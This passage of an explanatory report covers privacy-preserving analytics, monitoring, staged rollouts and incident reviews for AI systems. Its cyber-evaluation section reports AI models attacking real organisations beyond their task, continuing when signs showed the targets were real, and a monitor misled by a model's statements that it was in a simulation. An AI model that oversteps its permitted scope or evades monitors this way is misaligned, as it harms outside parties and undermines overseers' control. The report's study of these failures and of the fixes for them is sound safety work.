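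Differential privacy, which PRISM applied to single names, makes that idea precise. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. Take two sets of data, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's contribution. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε, the results are almost equally likely whether or not Ana took part, so nobody can infer much about her from them. The term δ allows a very small chance that this limit fails.

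Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, satisfies the definition using only coin tosses. Suppose the provider wants to know how many phones uploaded the wrong chat last week. Each phone tosses a virtual coin and sends the true answer if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, regardless of whether it uploaded the wrong chat.

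A phone with the fault says "yes" 75% of the time, and one without it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ is zero. If 3,000 of 10,000 phones say "yes", the provider can estimate the share with the fault, *p*:

0.25 + 0.5p = 0.30, so p = 0.10

An estimated 1,000 phones had the fault, with a margin of error of about 170 at 95% confidence because of the coin tosses. But a "yes" from Ana's phone means there is only a 25% chance that it had the fault, because most "yes" answers come from the second coin.

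Repetition weakens the protection, as it does with PRISM's altered names. If her phone tosses new coins each week and answers "yes" four times, the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the provider can be fairly sure that the true answer is "yes".

The noise can be much smaller if a trusted party counts the true answers and adds it only to the total. With the same ε, a standard method would give a typical error of about 1.3 phones, compared with 87 for the coin tosses. However, it is hard to find a party that everyone can trust with the true answers.

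### Google's confidential federated analytics

Google uses TEEs as that party. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced that Google first used this system to discover new words in its phone keyboard. According to InfoQ (2025), the system adds noise to the word counts before it picks out the frequent words.

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a version that can analyse free text. It runs on transcripts from Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones, and works like this:

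1. The phone selects some transcripts, if its user has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone".
2. It checks that the service that manages the keys runs software from a public log. It then encrypts the transcripts and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process them.
3. The key service, itself in a TEE, gives the decryption keys only to those programs, and only if they also run in TEEs.
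4. A language model with 4 billion parameters reads each transcript there and assigns it a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
5. Another program limits how much each upload can count, adds up the topics and adds noise.
6. Google's analysts receive the noisy totals.

The model can also grade summaries that the phone generated. A provider could use these grades to check Ana's local model on real chats instead of synthetic ones.

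Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the policy fixes the privacy settings but not the question the model answers. Analysts can change the question because the noise protects each upload whatever they ask. Someone who checks the policy can confirm that only noisy totals leave the system, but not what Google asked the model. A user might reasonably object to a question such as "is the user frustrated?", even if nobody can trace the answer to her.

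The two accounts also differ on whether the protection applies to a user or an upload. Lagzdin and Ramage write that ε is 1 per user, while Cheu and colleagues write that the system currently protects each upload separately. The accounts agree only if each person contributes one upload. If Ana's phone sent ten, the guarantee for all of them together would be ε = 10. Her data could then make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times at ε = 1. Google plans to let analysts define the protection per person and per week.

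Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that observers might still learn something from the length of encrypted data or the timing of the programs. Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes old uploads on schedule. The servers use AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the technologies that researchers broke in 2025 by placing cheap hardware in the memory socket.

### Rare harms that the totals hide

By definition, a differentially private total cannot reveal a single case. Suppose an alarm based on the totals goes off by mistake in 1% of weeks. If ε is 1 and Ana's assistant sends one disastrous message, the chance of an alarm that week rises to at most about 2.7%, so the provider will almost certainly not notice.

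A dozen cases may or may not show. If the provider has listed "threatening letter" as a category in advance, noise at ε = 1 would typically change the total by three or less, so twelve letters would stand out from zero. If nobody thought of the category, the system has to discover it, and it must then suppress small groups so that a group of one does not give someone away. With δ at one in a million, a common rule sets the threshold at

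1 + ln(1 / 2δ) / ε ≈ 14

Twelve cases of a new harm would probably stay hidden.

Mistakes by the model that sorts the text can matter more than the noise. If it wrongly labels one in a thousand harmless letters as threatening, a million letters produce 1,000 false cases, which make the twelve real ones hard to detect. The limit on each upload also undercounts the heaviest contributors. Google's system can set this limit automatically at about the 83rd percentile, so a fault that occurs 500 times on one phone may look like one that occurred twice.

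Providers can fill part of this gap by letting users report problems. Ana could choose to send a bad summary and the messages it was based on, after her phone shows her what the report will include. Such reports cover only the faults that users notice and choose to report, and Ana's would contain her flatmates' words as well as her own.

### Monitoring that reads conversations

The operator of an ordinary cloud service can look at conversations directly. SentinelLABS notes that the large providers have fraud teams, usage limits and software that detects abuse, and can close accounts. Other methods reveal more than noisy totals but less than the full conversations. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations and group the summaries, so staff can see patterns without opening every chat.

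Take the user who writes a hundred fraudulent letters to tenants:

| Monitoring | What staff can learn | What happens to the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| People or software read conversations | The text and the account | The provider can connect the letters and close the account |
| A model summarises conversations | Groups of similar requests, and the accounts if the provider keeps that link | Staff may notice the group, and must then decide whether to open the chats |
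| Noisy totals | How common each type of request is | The total for letters to tenants rises a little, and nobody can find the user |

People who favour reading users' chats can point out that the victims of misuse never agreed to the privacy promise. Tenants, for example, gain nothing from the confidentiality of a chat in which someone plans to cheat them. Staff who read the text can also recognise harms that nobody listed in advance and reconstruct what happened after an incident.

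However, stored conversations attract thieves and curious employees, and courts can order their release. Reading flagged conversations also exposes mostly innocent people. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, then a million conversations produce about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Staff would read about a hundred innocent people's private chats for each real case. Determined offenders can also move to an unmonitored model, including one on somebody else's open server.

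That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of the servers in the scans run small models. Monitoring the strongest cloud models still makes serious misuse harder. False alarms are a better reason to limit monitoring, especially where the possible harm is slight. For a model that summarises flat chats, totals with added noise and user reports seem enough. A cloud model that could substantially help with a serious crime needs closer monitoring. Software in the protected environment could count each account's refused requests and block the account after several, without showing anyone the text. The provider would then have to weaken its promises of deletion and anonymity, and tell users it had done so.

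### Releasing a new version in stages

Giving a new version to a few phones first can limit the harm from faults the provider has not found. In a staged rollout, 1% of phones might get the new model, then 10%, then all of them, with a pause to look for problems at each stage. The provider should pick the phones at random within each chip family rather than asking for volunteers, who tend to have new phones and good connections. A split system is least likely to fail under those conditions.

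Each stage needs enough phones and time for faults to appear. Suppose a fault affects one phone in 2,000 each day. With 1,000 phones, there is a 61% chance of seeing no cases on the first day and a 3% chance of seeing none in a week. With 10,000 phones, the chance of seeing none is below 1% on the first day. The provider must also be able to detect the cases. In a week, 10,000 phones would have about 35 cases, which would be detectable in a total with noise added centrally but not with randomised response, where each phone adds noise to its own report.

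Silent running, often called shadow mode, finds some faults before they affect users. The old and new versions process the same request and software compares their answers, but the user sees only the old version's answer. On Ana's phone, the comparison can stay on the device, and only a noisy count of disagreements needs to leave it. The new version must not have working tools, or Ana's landlord could get two notes. The mediator can instead record what the new version would have done.

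A second model also uses memory and battery, so the phone might run it only while charging, on requests from earlier in the day. The phone would then have to keep those requests for longer, which the privacy assessment has to cover. Silent running also can't show how a conversation would have continued, because Ana doesn't see the second model's answers and so can't reply to them.

Rollback returns a system to its previous version, but it cannot recall messages already sent. In the cloud it can take minutes. A phone needs either a stored copy of the old model, which might occupy 1.7 gigabytes, or a new download. The provider should decide beforehand which result will trigger a rollback, and rehearse it with the device and cloud parts together, since the old local model may not be able to read summaries that the new one stored. Security checks that block outdated software, like those now in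 WhatsApp's app, might also block the version the provider wants to restore. The provider can avoid this by publishing the old model again as a new release.

The speed of a repair also depends on how the model reached the device. Agyemang and colleagues describe three routes for Apple's models. Some are part of the operating system, so a fault in one remains until Apple releases a system update and the owner installs it. Others arrive separately, either as variants that Apple can compare with each other or as downloads on demand. The researchers also found identical files on phones, tablets and television boxes, so one fault can need repairs on all three.

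### Phones that miss an update

Some phones will not get the repair because their storage is full, they are not in use, their maker has stopped supporting them, or their owners have blocked updates. If 95% of a million phones update within a month, 50,000 still run the faulty version. A phone with an old operating system may still have current models. Agyemang and colleagues found four message-filter files on an iPhone X with iOS 16 that were identical to files in iOS 26. The provider therefore has to track the version of each component as well as the phone's operating system.

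The cloud half gives the provider some control over outdated phones. When one connects, the server can refuse its risky requests and still answer harmless ones. The provider can also send a small settings file that turns off one capability, such as sending messages, because a few kilobytes will often download when a 1.7-gigabyte model will not.

A phone that never connects needs a limit set in advance. Its mediator could block unapproved messages after 30 days without an update, but still allow chat summaries and drafts. Ana should see why the feature has stopped and how to restore it. Like the app's filters, this limit does not stop an owner who wants to misuse the model.

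The provider must also not assume that the assistant works on phones that send no reports. A fault that crashes the assistant may prevent the report as well, and a phone that has been offline since the release cannot have sent one. If 900,000 of a million phones report no problem and the rest send nothing, the provider does not know whether the assistant works on the other 100,000. It should publish the number of phones that sent no reports next to the failure rate, and keep testing the old local model with each new cloud model for as long as a substantial number of people use the two together.

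## Incident reports from test environments, devices and fleets

Monitoring shows how often a known fault occurs, while an incident report traces a failure back to its causes. The three cases below come from a set of test machines, a personal computer and a fleet of cars. In each, a company relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

### Cyber tests with a live internet connection

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can attack computers so that they know which safeguards it needs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have used the security company Irregular for such tests. The model typically gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret hidden on another machine. It runs without the released product's filters so that testers can measure its full ability.

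Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online, and some models attacked real organisations. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

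| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents at Anthropic |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its records and stops all cyber evaluations the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and the three organisations |
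| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| Early August | OpenAI and Meta disclose incidents in Irregular's test environment |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident and a revised diagnosis |

According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026), the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web domain. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's model also compromised an outside organisation. By November, Google had become the fourth company to disclose an incident in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

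### A laboratory, a contractor and an unchecked setting

Anthropic wrote the statement that there was no internet access, and Irregular ran the test environment, which was supposed to be offline. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls for these tests were not set up as intended.

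Each company could have reviewed its own part and found nothing obviously wrong. The prompt would have been accurate on a closed network, and test networks are sometimes opened deliberately. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. The fault came from combining that prompt with an open network, much as faults in the handover between a phone and its cloud service come from how the two parts interact.

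Irregular was also short of time, since it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for a customer. It had checked that the fictional company's name didn't belong to a real company, but missed a little-known domain. Someone can also register a name after the check.

The two companies' accounts don't fully agree. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to one evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be right if the scenarios shared a faulty network setting. But then switching off one scenario would not have fixed the problem, so a customer needs to know exactly what Irregular repaired.

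### Six runs among 141,006

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were involved in the incidents. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 runs includes at least one of the six is

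1 − (1 − 1,000 / 141,006)^6 ≈ 4%

The sample would need about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including a real attack, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Irregular points out that ordinary security software flags most of what a model does in these tests, because attacking computers is the task. The real attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

The open connection was much easier to find than the attacks. It was probably there in every run of an affected test, so the network check in the sandbox acceptance test would have revealed it.

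The July search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to look for the relevant records missed a set of them. Staff found the set, which contained the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity.

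Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have detected the attacks. One monitor, which reads records after a run, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The rate was low because the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident the reasoning helped, because the monitor detected the harm only after the model had described it. It would therefore be sensible to run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

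### A diagnosis that changed in six weeks

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it thought the models had also behaved badly, and it regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

The company reran the models from points in the original records, changing the evidence about whether the targets were real. Mythos 5 continued its attack even with clearer signs that they were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had stopped its attack in the original test but continued in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

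Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The other scored slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found this version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

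### New rules for testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations, and also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It resumed the evaluations by the end of August, with conditions for its partners. The new rules it published on 31 August address most of the faults directly.

| Fault | New rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody had tested the network | No internet access by default, and a check before every evaluation |
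| The prompt made a false claim | Give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a description |
| The prompt did not limit where the model could look | State which targets, actions and networks are allowed |
| A model that cannot reach its target looks for another | Confirm beforehand that the task can be solved |
| People reviewed records late or not at all | Use a monitor that knows the limits of the exercise, stops the run and alerts a person |

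The change in wording is useful because an instruction still applies if someone changes the network, which would make a description false. But the model may not follow the instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals of emergency shutdowns.

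The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during tests to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside their task. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. Testers who need realistic results will probably keep asking for some internet access, so they need limits that work while the connection is open.

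In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases that cover containment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For Irregular's tests, such a case would have needed evidence that the network was closed. Its value would depend on someone other than the author checking that evidence.

Contracts could also help customers learn about a fault that a contractor discovers months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends recording the configuration used in every evaluation. The contractor could then tell each customer whether its runs were affected.

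### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently. METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both parties can extend it. Separately, Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access.

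Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under much narrower terms in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing from the review.

Giving assessors wider access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how fast the company's research is progressing, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This reason seems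 weaker for a report on a network fault, because other testers need the details to avoid the same mistake.

### Recall and the data that stayed on the computer

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new class of Windows computers. Recall takes frequent screenshots, extracts the text and lets users search everything they have seen. Microsoft stressed that the screenshots stay on the computer and that the disk is encrypted.

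As on the hospital's server, disk encryption protects the data only until the system decrypts it, which Windows does for the user's programs after login. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported within days that Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database that other software could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, then published a tool that collected the data automatically. Malware that previously had to wait for a password could now search months of screen text.

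Recall also put other people at risk. If Ana used it and opened her flat's group chat on her computer, Recall would save her flatmates' messages, including any they later deleted. A controlling partner who knew her password could read them all.

Researchers found the problem before the planned release on 18 June. On 7 June Microsoft said that it would leave Recall off unless users chose it, and would require them to confirm their identity before viewing the pictures. A week later it postponed the release. In September 2024 it described a new design:

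- Recall encrypts the pictures and the database with keys that the computer's security chip protects.
- Software decrypts them only inside an enclave, a part of memory that the hypervisor separates from the rest of Windows.
- The user has to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face, fingerprint or PIN login, and access expires after a time.
- A filter tries to leave out passwords and card numbers.
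- Users can remove Recall completely.

Microsoft also hired an outside company to try to break into the new version. It released the feature to testers in November 2024 and more widely in April 2025.

The redesign addressed the worst fault, but the filter was unreliable. In December 2024 the technology site Tom's Hardware found that the filter caught card details on two shops' payment pages but missed a card number typed into a text editor. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screen capture on Windows by default to keep its users' conversations out of Recall. This protects people who never agreed to Recall but whose messages appear on someone else's screen.

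Recall was still optional in 2026. In January the news site Windows Central reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was reconsidering it. In April Hagenah published a new version of his tool. He considered the encrypted store sound, but showed that malware could obtain data after the user had unlocked the store and Recall had passed the data to another program. Microsoft replied that this did not cross a security boundary, which is consistent with how Windows generally lets a user's programs access that user's data. But Recall collects far more data in one place than most programs do, and users may reasonably expect stronger protection for it.

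### Waymo's queue for remote confirmation

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The car, which is the edge part of this system, drives itself but can request that remote staff confirm its interpretation of an unusual situation. In its account of 23 December, Waymo said that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for an answer.

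A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 remote staff each answer two requests a minute, so together they can answer 80. There are 800 cars, and each makes one request for every eight minutes of driving. At first they make 100 requests a minute, so the queue grows. Waiting cars make no new requests, which means the queue stops growing when only *D* cars are still driving:

D / 8 = 80, so D = 640

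The other 160 cars are then stopped at junctions, each for two minutes. If the cars send requests twice as often, 480 of them are stopped for six minutes each. If they send requests half as often, the 800 cars make only 50 requests a minute and there is no lasting queue. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows how a precaution that works in a small outage can fail in a larger one.

Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation step early in its deployment and needed to adapt it to a larger fleet. It said it would give cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue, but the cars will have to make more decisions correctly without help, so Waymo has to test again how they handle junctions where the traffic lights are out.

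California's Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two regulators of driverless taxis, said it was looking into the event. At a city hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's emergency management department described another problem with the link to remote staff, saying that a city emergency dispatcher had waited almost an hour on hold with Waymo during the outage. City officials also objected that police officers and firefighters had to move stalled cars.

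Waymo later told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio may be ample when cars need help at different times, but it gives little indication of whether there would be enough assistants during a power cut or an earthquake, when hundreds of cars may need help at once.

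### Which reviews could have caught the faults

| Fault | Review that would probably have caught it | Review that would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access in the cyber tests | A network check before the first run | Reading each company's documents separately |
| Recall's readable database | A threat model that includes malware and other people with access to the account | Capturing network traffic |
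| Waymo's backlog | A simulation of the whole fleet in a city without power, with the usual number of remote staff | Tests of single cars |

The network check is the easiest of these, because a tester can do it in minutes without knowing anything about the model. A joint document review could also have helped if the reviewers had named one owner for the sandbox.

A network capture would have supported Microsoft's claim about Recall, because the pictures did stay on the computer. The reviewer needed to ask who else could read them. An expert could then have confirmed the fault by using a second program under the same account to read the pictures, much as the outside researchers did.

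Waymo's case is harder because a staged rollout can hide a fault that depends on the size of the fleet. In the simple model, 100 cars asking twice as often would make only 25 requests a minute, and nobody would wait. A reviewer has to ask which events could make every device need the server or its staff at once. For the provider of Ana's assistant, one such event could be a faulty update that makes every local model pass its requests to the cloud.

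### Missing rates, undisclosed cases and interested parties

None of these reports provides a failure rate that applies elsewhere. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But four of Anthropic's six runs came from one test whose fictional target shared a name with a real company. A different target name might have led to no such runs, or to more if it was better known. Waymo published the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but a reviewer would also need the number of requests and how long each car waited.

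The number of known incidents depends on how hard companies look for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies must report an incident only once they know about it. A developer that searches less thoroughly may therefore have a cleaner record. Contractors may also keep their customers' incidents confidential. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were publicly known to be involved then.

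The companies that explain the causes also have reputations and contracts to protect. Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. Professor Woodward told The Record that this was probably true but could mislead, because the organisations the models attacked were not Irregular's customers. Irregular also argued that its incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, but Anthropic later ran experiments and found serious problems in how its models had behaved. Anthropic is an interested party too, but it published the full record of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check part of its analysis.
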